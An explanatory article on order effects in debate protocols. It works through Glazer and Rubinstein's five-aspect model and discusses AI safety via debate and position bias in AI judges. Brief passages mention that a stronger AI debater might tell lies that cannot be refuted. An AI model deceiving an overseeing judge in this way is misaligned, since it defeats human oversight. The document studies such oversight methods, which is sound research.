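# Order effects and asymmetry in debate protocols for judging arguments

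## What a debate protocol is, and three ways in which order can matter

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two parties with opposed interests argue before a third, who then decides between them. Courts, debating competitions and some experimental methods for supervising artificial intelligence use such rules. Economists and computer scientists study them with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the other does. They ask, among other things, whether it matters who speaks first. The order can change the result for several separate reasons, even when both sides are equally able and their arguments carry equal weight, and it sometimes does so under the best available rules.

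Suppose a homeowner refuses to pay a builder for renovating five rooms. A different surveyor has inspected each room, and a small-claims judge would side with the builder if at least three of the five were sound. Both parties know all the findings, but the judge knows none of them and has time to hear only one witness from each side. The homeowner goes first and calls the surveyor who found faults in the kitchen. The builder then calls a surveyor who found another room sound. The judge has now heard about one bad room and one good one, so she can't decide the case by counting.

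The homeowner and the builder are the debaters: each wants the judge to reach one fixed conclusion, whatever the truth. The judge, whom economists often call the listener, decides who wins. Each room is an aspect, a piece of the truth that supports one side or the other. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) divides the rules of a debate into two parts. The procedural rule sets who speaks, in what order, and what each may say. The persuasion rule assigns a winner to every possible exchange of arguments. In the builder's case, the procedural rule gives each side one truthful witness, and the homeowner goes first. The persuasion rule might be that the builder wins if his witness inspected a room adjoining the one the homeowner complained about. A judge who can hear only two witnesses needs some rule like this, and some rules lead to fewer mistakes than others. A mistake is a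 state of the world in which the debate ends with the wrong conclusion. With more time, the judge could avoid mistakes by asking the builder to prove three rooms sound and ruling against him if he failed.

Glazer and Rubinstein also distinguish debates by what the debaters know when they choose their arguments. In a sequential debate, the second speaker hears the first before replying. The reply is a counterargument, and it "counters" the first argument if the second speaker then wins. In a simultaneous debate, both sides commit before hearing the other, as if each handed the judge a sealed envelope with a witness's name in it, though the judge still has to open one envelope first.

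AI researchers took up debate because they expect AI systems to produce answers that no human supervisor can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains the idea with the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a move recommended by a superhuman program is good. But if another copy of the program plays a countermove, and the two copies play on to the end of the game, the amateur only has to count the score. For questions in ordinary language, a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge can weigh these points even if she would not have thought of passports herself. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in such a contest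 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle questions far harder than any she could check alone.

### Three sources of an order effect

An order effect is any change in the outcome that comes from changing who speaks first, or whose words the judge reads first. One source is that the judge may interpret an argument differently when it is a reply. Suppose the builder answers the complaint about the kitchen with a good report on the attic. The judge may wonder why the builder did not call the surveyor who inspected the dining room next door, and conclude that the dining room has faults too. If the builder had spoken first, the same attic report would not have given the judge this reason to suspect the dining room.

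People do seem to interpret replies this way. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine disagreeing with a friend about a new band. The friend praises the musician on the far left, and the students had to choose whether it would be more persuasive to reply that the musician right next to him was terrible or that the fourth from the left was. About 66% chose the neighbour. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that someone who gives a distant counterargument is in effect admitting that no closer one was available, so the musicians in between must have been good.

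One objection is that the students may have assumed that neighbouring musicians resemble each other. In their earlier article, Glazer and Rubinstein had tried to avoid this objection by using a dispute over two television channels, in which an expert had written one report for each weekday and each side had time to quote only one. To counter a report on Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred to cite Wednesday's report over an equally favourable one for Thursday. These surveys were small, and they asked people to choose or rate a reply, so they don't show that a judge would decide differently. Still, the reasoning behind them doesn't require anyone to make an error. Even if the findings about the rooms are statistically independent, the judge can still learn something from the builder's choice among them, provided she knows what he was answering.

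Order can also matter because the second speaker knows what the first has said and can fit the reply to it. The game of matching pennies shows how large this advantage can be. Anne and Bob each show one side of a coin. Anne wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Dean (2017), in *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes from Columbia University, works through the version in which Anne moves after Bob. She copies whatever he shows and wins every time. If Bob goes second under the same rule, he wins every time by showing the opposite side. If they show their coins at the same moment, neither can do better than choose at random, and each wins half the time.

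In a debate the sides of the coin become arguments. Suppose one debater chooses an argument x and wants the judge's final belief φ(x, y) to be high, while the other chooses y and wants it low. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply a standard inequality:

max over x of min over y of φ(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of φ(x, y)

The left side is what the debater who wants a high belief can secure by speaking first, and the right side is what the same debater can secure by speaking second. Speaking second is never worse, because the second speaker can ignore what came before. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, matching pennies has −1 on the left and +1 on the right, the widest gap possible. But Kovařík and Carey show that the two sides are equal when the judge adds up independent pieces of evidence. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence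 available, whatever the opponent has said.

The inequality depends on two conditions. One is that the contest is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Dean gives a business example in which this condition fails and moving second hurts. Two firms that set their output at the same time earn 1/9 each. If one commits first and the other sees its decision, the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16, because the leader produces more, knowing the follower will cut back. Debate before a judge who must pick one winner is zero-sum, so this exception does not apply.

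The other condition, which matters more, is that the judge applies the same winning rule whoever speaks first. She can instead choose a rule that depends on the order. If Anne goes second in matching pennies but the judge awards her the win only when both coins show heads, the advantage is completely reversed, because Bob can guarantee a win by showing tails. The judge can also make a smaller correction. In Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect model, their best sequential rule makes mistakes in three of 32 equally likely states, two in favour of the first speaker and one in favour of the second. Each side deserves to win in 16 states, so the first speaker wins in 17, even though the opponent has heard everything before replying.

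Irving and colleagues suggest a similar correction for AI debate, modelled on komi, the 6.5 points that Go awards the second player to make up for moving second. Judges would have to give graded scores, and Irving and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to ask for them. They also suggest simultaneous moves, or two debates on each question so that each side goes second once, though two debates would give the judge twice as much to read.

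The remaining source of order effects is the judge's position bias, a tendency to favour whichever argument comes first, or last, even when the text is unchanged. This bias can occur without the judge inferring anything from a speaker's choices and without either debater gaining new information. Theory does not settle which position benefits. Kovařík and Carey's model favours the later speaker, but they note that in real debates anchoring on an early claim could favour the earlier one.

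### Telling the sources apart

Position bias is the easiest to isolate. A judge compares two independently written texts in both orders, and the test is whether it picks the same text each time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports this test for four AI judges, which each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent.

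Some of those flips may be noise. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge who has a real preference but picks the preferred text only with probability p, independently each time. The two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. The study's AI judges disagreed with themselves on 55.4% of pairs, too often for this kind of noise alone. A flip rate below one half isn't enough to distinguish such noise from position bias, but we can also count how often each slot wins both verdicts. The two counts should be about equal if the flips come from this kind of noise, whereas position bias makes one higher.

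A sequential debate cannot go through the swap test, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they compared sequential and simultaneous debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Their sequential debates favoured the second debater, who had an extra chance to attack and a last word that nobody could rebut. This order effect could come from better-aimed replies, from the judge's liking for whatever came last, or from both. In its next experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the same group avoided sequential debates and used simultaneous ones with the arguments swapped. Varying the order only from one question to the next is a poor substitute when there are few questions. In *AI Safety via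 Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged AI debates about four detective stories. The side accusing the real culprit always opened in two of them and the side accusing an innocent suspect in the other two, so any difference between first and second speakers could come from the stories themselves.

An experimenter could measure the value of information by comparing simultaneous and sequential debates on the same questions. Judges would read the two sides in the same order without knowing which format produced them, so the only difference would be whether the writer of the second text had seen the first.

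To test whether judges infer anything from a debater's choice of reply, an experimenter would keep the text the same and vary what the judges believe about it. The experimenter would tell half the judges that the builder called the attic surveyor in answer to the complaint about the kitchen, and the other half that both sides had named their witnesses in sealed envelopes. If the verdicts differ, the judges must be inferring something from the builder's choice. As a further check, the experimenter could allow the builder only one witness, whose testimony he cannot adapt, and tell the judges so. The builder then gains nothing from hearing the homeowner first, and calling that witness reveals nothing, so any remaining order effect is position bias.

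### Asymmetries between arguments, roles and debaters

Some differences between the two sides don't depend on who speaks first, though they are easy to mistake for order effects. If argument x counters y but y does not counter x, then x wins in either order, because it defeats y when it comes second and survives y when it comes first. Order decides the outcome when neither argument counters the other, in which case the first wins, or when each counters the other, in which case the last wins. Both cases occur in Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule for five aspects.

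Roles can also be unequal. Many AI protocols have a proposer, who puts forward an answer, and a critic, who looks for faults in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares a single speaker making a case to the judge with the same arrangement plus an opening statement from a critic. The proposer has to go first because the critic needs an answer to criticize. An experimenter can still swap the debaters' roles to see whether an advantage comes from the role or the debater.

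The debaters themselves can also be unequal. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute, and they propose to match ability by having one trained model play both sides. Even two identical copies are unequal when one has to defend a falsehood. Designers want that inequality, because debate can help the judge only if the truth is easier to defend. A debater's beliefs may matter too. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer, language models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. To separate such differences from the effects of order in the simultaneous debates, the experimenters had every pair of models argue both positions and showed the judge each transcript in both orders, for a total of 24 verdicts per question.

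## Which debate procedure makes the fewest mistakes: the five-aspect model

The dispute over the five rooms has the same form as the model in Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions*. The model has five aspects, numbered 1 to 5. Each aspect supports debater 1 or debater 2 with equal probability, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states. The debater supported by at least three aspects deserves to win, but only the debaters know the state. A debater "holds" an aspect if it supports his side. A state is written as the set of aspects that debater 1 holds, so in {1, 2, 5} debater 2 holds 3 and 4.

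A debater can argue only by truthfully revealing one aspect that supports his side, and he loses if he has none to reveal on his turn. The judge hears two arguments. She announces her persuasion rule beforehand and keeps to it, and the debaters then play as well as they can against each other. In a simultaneous debate, playing well may mean choosing at random, so a state in which the wrong side wins half the time counts as half a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the procedure and rule with the fewest total mistakes over the 32 states. Every wrong verdict counts the same, whether the true score is five to nothing or three to two.

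As in the builder's case, the judge learns almost nothing by counting arguments when each side makes one. The count is tied except in the two states where all five aspects favor one debater. If she tossed a coin in the other 30 states, she would make 15 mistakes on average, compared with 16 if she ignored the debate and tossed a coin in all 32. Nearly everything she can learn has to come from which arguments the debaters choose.

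The problem arises because two arguments can never prove a majority of five aspects. It would disappear with three aspects, since two would then be a majority. One debater could prove his whole case with two arguments, the judge could rule against him if he failed, and the opponent would have nothing to add.

### One debater makes both arguments

Suppose the judge hears only debater 1, who has to reveal two aspects. If any two are enough, he wins whenever he holds at least two. The procedure then makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which he holds exactly two and should lose.

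The judge makes fewer mistakes by accepting only certain pairs of aspects. In a draft of May 2000, Glazer and Rubinstein arrange the five aspects on a circle and let debater 1 win only if he has two neighbouring aspects. Any three aspects on the circle include two neighbours, so he still wins whenever he deserves to. He wins wrongly only in the five states where he holds two neighbours and nothing else. The published article uses a line instead. A line has only four neighbouring pairs, so he wins wrongly in four states, but he now also loses wrongly when he holds 1, 3 and 5, which again makes five mistakes in total.

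The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires two from the same group. If three of the rooms are on the ground floor and two are upstairs, a homeowner speaking alone would have to show two faulty rooms on the same floor. Anyone who holds three aspects must hold two in the same group, so debater 1 never loses unfairly. The judge accepts four pairs ({1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}), and each leads to one mistake.

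Four mistakes is the minimum. Every pair the judge accepts causes one mistake, in the state where debater 1 holds that pair and nothing else. Each pair belongs to exactly three of the ten possible trios. If she accepts p pairs, they cover at most 3p trios, leaving at least 10 − 3p trios with which debater 1 deserves to win but cannot. The total number of mistakes is therefore at least p + (10 − 3p) = 10 − 2p, which is four or more if p is three or less. If p is four or more, the accepted pairs alone cause at least four mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no other one-speaker rule does as well, apart from the same rule with the aspects renumbered or the debaters swapped.

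A sole speaker does much worse when there are many aspects and few arguments. Chevaleyre and Maudet find in *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates* that accepting any k arguments works badly until k is close to a majority, because a debater with a losing case can usually still show k aspects. They also consider a judge who names in advance the one set of aspects that debater 1 must hold. With 20 aspects, this judge's error rate is about 40% at best, and requiring a larger set does not lower it.

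### Both debaters commit at once

In the simultaneous procedure, each debater names one aspect. Glazer and Rubinstein again put the aspects on a circle, and debater 2 wins if his aspect is next to debater 1's. Otherwise debater 1 wins.

If debater 1 holds three aspects in a row, say {1, 2, 3}, he names the middle one. He also holds both of its neighbours, so debater 2 cannot name either, and debater 1 rightly wins. If debater 1 holds two aspects that are not neighbours, say {1, 3}, debater 2 names aspect 2, which lies between them, and rightly wins whichever of the two debater 1 named.

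The state {1, 2} is harder. Debater 2 can beat aspect 1 by naming 5 and aspect 2 by naming 3, but he has no argument that beats both. If debater 1 names 1 with probability p, debater 2 wins with probability p by naming 5 and with probability 1 − p by naming 3. Debater 1 does best to make these equal, at p = ½, so each side wins half the time, as in matching pennies. Debater 1 should lose, so the state counts as half a mistake. There are five states like this one. In five more, such as {1, 2, 4}, debater 1 holds three aspects that are not all in a row, and he wins only half the time although he should always win. Together, these ten states count as five mistakes.

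Glazer and Rubinstein give five mistakes as the minimum for simultaneous debate, but this is slightly too high. In their proof, they consider the 20 states with a score of three to two. In each state, the deserving side is sure to win only if it has an argument that beats everything the opponent can say. If it has none, the opponent can win at least half the time. The minimum therefore depends on how many of these states a rule can make sure wins for the deserving side.

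Each debater has five arguments, and there are 20 ways to pair an argument of debater 1's with a different aspect named by debater 2. Each pairing has one winner, so the ten arguments have 20 wins between them. An argument that beats two of the four it can meet gives its user a deserved sure win in one state. One that beats three gives deserved sure wins in three states but an undeserved one in a fourth. One that beats all four always wins, which by itself causes five mistakes. Under the circle rule, every argument beats exactly two others, which gives ten sure wins and leaves ten states with half a mistake each.

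If one argument never wins, two arguments beat three others each, and the other seven beat two each, the deserved sure wins rise to 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. Of the seven remaining states, two are full mistakes and five are half mistakes, for a total of 4.5. Glazer and Rubinstein's sum gives 5.5 for such a rule because it counts each full mistake one and a half times.

Under one such rule, debater 2 wins against aspect 1 by naming any aspect, against 2 only by naming 3, against 3 by naming 1 or 4, against 4 by naming 1 or 5, and against 5 by naming 1 or 2. Debater 1 then wrongly wins for certain in {2, 3}, by naming 2, and wrongly loses for certain in {3, 4, 5}, because debater 2 can name 1. The half mistakes are at {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 5}.

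The error in the sum does not change which procedure is best. With the sum corrected, a simultaneous rule leads to at least (10 − z)/2 mistakes, where z is the number of arguments that never win for the debater who makes them. If z is greater than three, some opposing argument always wins and there are at least five mistakes. So every simultaneous rule leads to at least 3.5 mistakes, and a case-by-case check of the rules with z = 2 or z = 3 raises this minimum to 4.5. Sequential debate can reduce the number of mistakes to three.

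### One debater answers the other

In the sequential procedure, the judge decides which replies count as successful counterarguments to each opening. The first two columns below show Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule. The third shows what debater 1 must hold to be safe with that opening, which is the aspect raised and every aspect that could counter it.

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins only by replying with | Debater 1 is safe if he holds |
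|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4, 5 |

Debater 1 wins whenever the aspects he holds include one of the five sets in the third column. Two of these sets are pairs, so he wrongly wins in the states {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Of the ten trios, three contain {1, 2}, three contain {3, 4}, and three are the sets {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. He wrongly loses with the remaining trio, {1, 3, 5}, because debater 2 can answer an opening of 1 with 2, and an opening of 3 or 5 with 4. Any four aspects include one of the five sets, and no single aspect does, so the rule leads to three mistakes in all.

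As with the attic report, the judge can learn from a failed reply about aspects that nobody has mentioned. If debater 1 opens with aspect 2 and debater 2 answers with aspect 4, she can infer that debater 2 holds neither 3 nor 5, since he would have won with either. Debater 1 must therefore hold 2, 3 and 5, which is a majority, whereas a sole speaker can show her only two aspects. Blanchenay's seminar slides, *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (2010), describe the advantage as making it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" his opponent.

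Debater 1 deserves to win with any of ten trios, but he has only five openings, and each opening tests one set. If every opening tested a trio, he could never win a case he deserved to lose, but the five openings would not cover all ten trios. Some openings therefore have to test pairs, each of which covers three trios but allows one undeserved win.

The same trade-off shows that no sequential rule gets below three mistakes. Consider how many of the safe sets are pairs:

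- With no pairs, the five sets cover at most five of the ten trios, so there are at least five mistakes.
- With one pair, the pair covers three trios and the other four sets cover at most four more. At least three trios are missing, and the pair itself costs one mistake, for a total of at least four.
- With two pairs, the pairs cover at most six trios and the other three sets at most three more. At least one trio is missing and the pairs cost two mistakes, for a total of at least three.
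- With three or more pairs, the pairs alone cost at least three mistakes.

A safe set with only one aspect would be worse than any of these. Debater 1 could win whenever he held that aspect, including in the five states where he holds at most one other.

Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that every optimal procedure is sequential. They also prove that every optimal rule violates the debate consistency principle, which requires that if two arguments oppose each other, the same one should win regardless of which comes first.

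### Accuracy and balance

A procedure can be accurate and still favour one side. Each debater deserves to win in 16 states, so one who wins in more gets undeserved help from the rules. The table below compares the procedures on accuracy and bias. A half mistake counts as half a win for the side it helps.

| Procedure and rule | Mistakes | Share of states decided correctly | Mistakes favouring debater 1 | Mistakes favouring debater 2 | States debater 1 wins |
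|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 alone, any two aspects | 10 | 69% | 10 | 0 | 26 |
| Debater 1 alone, neighbours on a circle | 5 | 84% | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| Debater 1 alone, two from one group | 4 | 88% | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Simultaneous, circle rule | 5 | 84% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Simultaneous, 4.5-mistake rule | 4.5 | 86% | 2 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Sequential, Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule | 3 | 91% | 2 | 1 | 17 |

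The simultaneous circle rule is perfectly balanced but leads to more mistakes than the best sequential rule, which gives the first speaker one extra state. The sole speaker's rule is more accurate than either simultaneous rule, though all four of its mistakes favor the same side.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention that another kind of optimal sequential rule exists, and one is easy to construct. Suppose 2 counters 1, 3 or 5 counters 2, 4 counters 3, 5 counters 4, and 1 or 3 counters 5. The safe sets are then {1, 2}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {1, 3, 5}. They cover all ten trios, so debater 1 never loses when he should win, but he wrongly wins with each of the three pairs. This rule also makes three mistakes, but the first speaker wins in 19 states instead of 17. The lower-bound proof rules out any other total, because exactly three mistakes require either two safe pairs and one uncovered trio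 or three safe pairs and no uncovered trios. The first speaker therefore wins in 17 or 19 states under every optimal rule, which more than makes up for the second speaker's advantage.

The circle rule shows how much the advantage of speaking second is worth if the judge doesn't correct for it. In each of three cases, debater 2 still wins by naming a neighbour, and only the timing changes. When the debaters speak at once, ten states are a coin toss, and debater 1 wins in 16 states on average. If debater 1 speaks first, debater 2 doesn't have to guess, so debater 1 wins only in the 11 states where he holds three or more in a row. If debater 2 speaks first, debater 1 also wins in the ten coin-toss states, for a total of 21. The judge makes five mistakes in all three cases. Hearing the opponent first therefore moves five states from one side to the other without changing her accuracy. The number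 of mistakes falls to three only when she redesigns the rule for the order in which the debaters speak.

A judge who wants both accuracy and balance can toss a coin to decide who opens. Under the 17-state rule, each debater wins in 17 states when he speaks first and 15 when he speaks second, so with the coin toss he wins in 16 on average, and the number of mistakes stays at three.

### What the limits on the debate are responsible for

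The model depends on the limit on length, because a judge who could hear three arguments from one debater would never be wrong. But two other changes also remove every mistake, without adding any evidence. Both show that the limit on length causes mistakes only when combined with the limits on what a debater may say.

In one of these variants, Glazer and Rubinstein let debater 1 list three aspects that he claims favor him, without proving any. Debater 2 wins if and only if he can show that one of them favors him instead. If debater 1 deserves to win, he can list three aspects that do favor him, and debater 2 cannot refute any of them. If debater 1 deserves to lose, any three aspects he lists include at least one that favors debater 2, who can prove it and win. Every verdict is therefore right, and the judge examines at most one piece of evidence, fewer than in the ordinary sequential debate.

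In the other variant, the debaters still reveal one aspect each and can't lie, but debater 1 may reveal an aspect that he does not hold. The aspects are arranged in a circle, so 1 follows 5. If debater 1 shows that he holds aspect i, debater 2 must show that he holds one of the next two to win. If debater 1 concedes aspect i, debater 2 must show that he holds the one before it or one of the two after it. Under the best ordinary rule, debater 1 unfairly loses when he holds {1, 3, 5}. Here he wins by conceding aspect 4, because debater 2 would have to show 3, 5 or 1 and holds none of them.

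Both variants work because they give debater 1 as many openings as there are trios. In the ordinary sequential debate, he has five openings to cover ten trios. He has ten openings if he lists three aspects, or if he can either claim or concede any one of the five. Each opening can then test exactly one trio, and the judge no longer has to accept any pairs. Letting the judge choose who speaks second, depending on the opening, doesn't have this effect. Glazer and Rubinstein report that the minimum for such mixed procedures is still three mistakes.

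The listing variant requires more of the second speaker. Debater 1 may now say false things, and the judge is protected only if debater 2 knows which item is false and can prove it. Debater 2 always does in the model, but in a real dispute debater 1 would win with a false item that debater 2 failed to spot.

Another restriction is that the judge must be able to explain her rule. The best sequential rule is a list of numbers with no evident logic, and Glazer and Rubinstein doubt that people would use such a rule. They also consider rules that use only terms natural to the subject. One of their examples divides five cities into those in the Far East and those elsewhere, which has the same structure as rooms on two floors. If the second speaker must answer an argument about one floor with a room on the same floor, there are seven mistakes, and no sequential rule stated in these terms does better.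 The best rule for a single speaker needs only the same two terms and leads to four mistakes.

In their later note, Glazer and Rubinstein consider judges who can describe the aspects only in certain terms. If the five aspects stand in a line and the judge can distinguish only neighbours from non-neighbours, the best sequential rule requires a neighbour in reply and makes five mistakes. If the aspects are one single person and two married couples, and the judge cannot tell the couples apart, the minimum is six mistakes. If she can say only that one aspect ranks above or below another, the minimum is ten. The advantage of sequential debate therefore depends on the judge being able to apply an arbitrary-looking table, and a judge limited to plain categories may do better to hear one side twice.

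The judge may keep to her rule even without promising to, because Glazer and Rubinstein describe a way of playing under which the table also gives her best guess after she hears both arguments. Debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered argument that debater 2 cannot counter, or with his lowest-numbered one if debater 2 can counter them all. Debater 2 replies with his lowest-numbered successful counterargument, or with his lowest-numbered aspect if he has none. Suppose debater 1 opens with 1 and debater 2 replies with 2. The states consistent with this are {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {1, 3, 5}. Debater 2 deserves to win in four of the five, so the judge has no reason to depart from the table. Other ways of playing are also stable, however, and one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural produces seven mistakes. Announcing the rule beforehand helps everyone settle on the way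 of playing that produces fewer.

### Beyond five aspects

Glazer and Rubinstein state that they are not offering a general theory of debates, and their result is about one small example. The sequential procedure can look less attractive under a different account of limited attention. Blanchenay's slides describe work in progress by Levy and Razin, in which two debaters bid for a judge's two slots of attention. One proposal can be explained in a single slot, while the other needs both. The simple proposal always wins when the debaters bid for the slots in turn, and wins three times in four when they bid for both at once. Neither proposal is the right one in this model, so bidding in turn improves the simple proposal's chances without making the decision more accurate. The result depends on each debater preferring the rival proposal to no decision.

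In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) develop a more general theory of simultaneous debates. Their judge knows which arguments each debater could make in every possible state and chooses a rule that sets each debater's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. They prove that deciding whether a mistake-free rule exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly. The five-aspect model is small enough to avoid this difficulty. It has 20 possible pairs of different aspects, so there are 2²⁰ rules of each two-speaker kind, about a million, and a computer can check them all.

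Heckett and Conitzer also show that the judge can make very few mistakes if the right side has many more arguments. In their example, a politician consults two economists about whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 known cases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other. Each must submit four, which both can do easily, so the politician can't tell from the submissions who has more. But the first economist can choose four cases in 35,960 ways, and the second in only 70. If the politician ranks all possible submissions at random, announces the ranking and rewards the economist whose submission ranks higher, the economist with fewer cases wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If the economists know each other's evidence, a more elaborate rule reduces the probability of error to less than 0.004%.

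Such methods are much less accurate when the score is close. In the five-aspect model, a random ranking would let the wrong side win two times in five when the score is three to two, and one time in five when it is four to one. Over the 32 states, it would make 20 × 2/5 + 10 × 1/5 = 10 mistakes, compared with 4.5 for the best simultaneous rule and 3 for the best sequential one. The details of the procedure matter so much in Glazer and Rubinstein's model because most of its states are close cases.

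Their rules also have to name a winner without using chance. Heckett and Conitzer give an example of a simultaneous debate in which sometimes leaving the verdict to chance lowers the judge's error to 5%, from at least 5.6%. In the sequential model, chance cannot reduce the number of mistakes below three. Suppose the judge lets debater 1 win with some probability that depends on the opening and reply. She could get the same result by secretly drawing a number between 0 and 1 and letting him win if his probability exceeds it. Each number she might draw gives an ordinary rule with at least three mistakes, and the debaters' best moves stay the same, so the average is also at least three. This argument does not apply to simultaneous debate over five aspects, and neither paper works out whether leaving some verdicts to chance could reduce the number of mistakes there from 4.5 to three.

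## When speaking first changes which argument wins

Under the best sequential rule, the same argument can win or lose depending on which side spoke first. For example, the rooms in the builder's case might be numbered 1 to 5, with room 1 faulty and room 4 sound. If the homeowner opens with room 1 and the builder replies with room 4, the homeowner wins. If the builder opens with room 4 and the homeowner replies with room 1, the builder wins. The judge learns the same two facts in both cases, but she rules for whoever spoke first.

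When speaking order changes which argument wins, the debate violates the debate consistency principle, which has two published versions. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein rule out any pair of arguments that the first speaker always wins. If x wins when y is the reply, y must not win when x is the reply. In a later note, they require exactly one of any two arguments to counter the other, which also rules out a pair that the second speaker always wins.

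Five aspects make ten pairs. Looking up each pair in the best rule, in both orders, gives these results:

| Result | Pairs of arguments |
|---|---|
| The same argument wins in either order | 2 beats 1, 1 beats 5, 5 beats 2, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 4, 4 beats 3 |
| The first speaker always wins | 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 5 |
| The second speaker always wins | 4 and 5 |

In six pairs, the same argument wins regardless of which goes first. But even these results form cycles, so they cannot be used to rank the arguments by strength. Argument 2 beats 1, 1 beats 5, and 5 beats 2. Likewise, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 4, and 4 beats 3.

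Letting arguments beat each other in a cycle can help a judge even when order plays no part. Heckett and Conitzer describe a simultaneous debate with three arguments and three equally likely scenarios. In each scenario, each side has one argument, and the deserving side's argument beats the other's under the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A judge who follows those rules never makes a mistake. If she ranked the three arguments instead, the wrong side would have the top one in one of the three scenarios and would win.

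### Why every optimal rule violates the principle

To satisfy even the weaker 2001 version, a rule needs at least one winning reply for each of the ten pairs of arguments. The best rule has only eight winning replies: one each against openings 1 and 3, and two each against openings 2, 4 and 5. Two of the eight are for the same pair, 4 and 5, so they cover only seven pairs. The other three pairs have no winning reply in either order.

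The same count works for every rule that makes three mistakes. Such a rule has either two safe pairs and three safe trios, or three safe pairs and two safe trios. An opening with a safe pair has one winning reply and an opening with a safe trio has two, so there are eight or seven winning replies in total. Under the alternative rule that lets the first speaker win in 19 states, the same argument wins in either order for seven pairs, and the first speaker always wins for the other three.

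In their proof, Glazer and Rubinstein count the pairs of aspects that lie together in some safe set. They put the maximum at eight, but their own table has nine such pairs. Aspects 3 and 5, for instance, both belong to the safe set {2, 3, 5}, although neither counters the other. Counting winning replies instead of these pairs repairs the proof and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

With only five openings for ten trios, the judge has to make some openings easy to defend, and that leaves too few winning replies to satisfy the principle.

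Glazer and Rubinstein do not work out what it would cost to impose the principle, but the same method gives the answer. A judge who imposes either version makes at least five mistakes. Suppose first that some argument has no winning reply. The principle then requires it to counter every other argument, so debater 1 wins exactly when he holds that one aspect, and the judge makes ten mistakes. Otherwise, consider how many openings have only one winning reply, and therefore a safe pair:

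- With none, the safe sets cover at most five of the ten trios, so there are at least five mistakes.
- With one, the other four openings need nine winning replies between them, so at most three can have safe trios. Together with the pair, they cover at most six trios. Four are missing, and the pair costs one more mistake.
- With two, one of the two arguments must counter the other, so their safe pairs overlap and cover at most five trios. The other openings need eight replies, which leaves room for at most two safe trios. At least three trios are missing, and the pairs cost two mistakes. (If the two safe pairs are identical, the total is at least six.)
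- With three, the other two openings need seven replies, so neither has a safe trio. The three pairs cover at most seven trios and cost three mistakes, for a total of at least six.

Four is impossible, because the six pairs among those four arguments would need six winning replies and the four openings have only four.

The judge can limit the mistakes to five by putting the five aspects on a circle and letting each one lose to the next two. Aspect 1 then loses to 2 and 3, aspect 2 loses to 3 and 4, and so on. The winner of each pair is the same whichever aspect is raised first. Debater 1 wins if he holds three aspects in a row, and wrongly loses with each of the other five trios.

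The variant that lets debater 1 concede an aspect makes no mistakes, and it uses the same list of winning replies to a claim. The concessions cover the five missing trios. So a rule can settle every pair consistently and make no mistakes. The conflict between consistency and accuracy comes from limiting debater 1 to claims about aspects he holds.

### What a reply reveals

The verdicts on rooms 1 and 4 make sense given what else the second speaker could have answered. When the homeowner opens with room 1, the builder would win by showing that room 2 is sound. If he shows room 4 instead, the judge can conclude that room 2 is faulty. The judge then knows of two faulty rooms and one sound one, so the homeowner is right unless rooms 3 and 5 are both sound.

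When the builder opens with room 4, the homeowner can win by showing a fault in room 2 or room 5. He shows room 1 instead, so the judge can infer that rooms 2 and 5 must both be sound. With room 4, that makes three sound rooms, so the builder is certainly right. The judge hears the same testimony in both orders, but learns about different rooms from what the second speaker leaves out.

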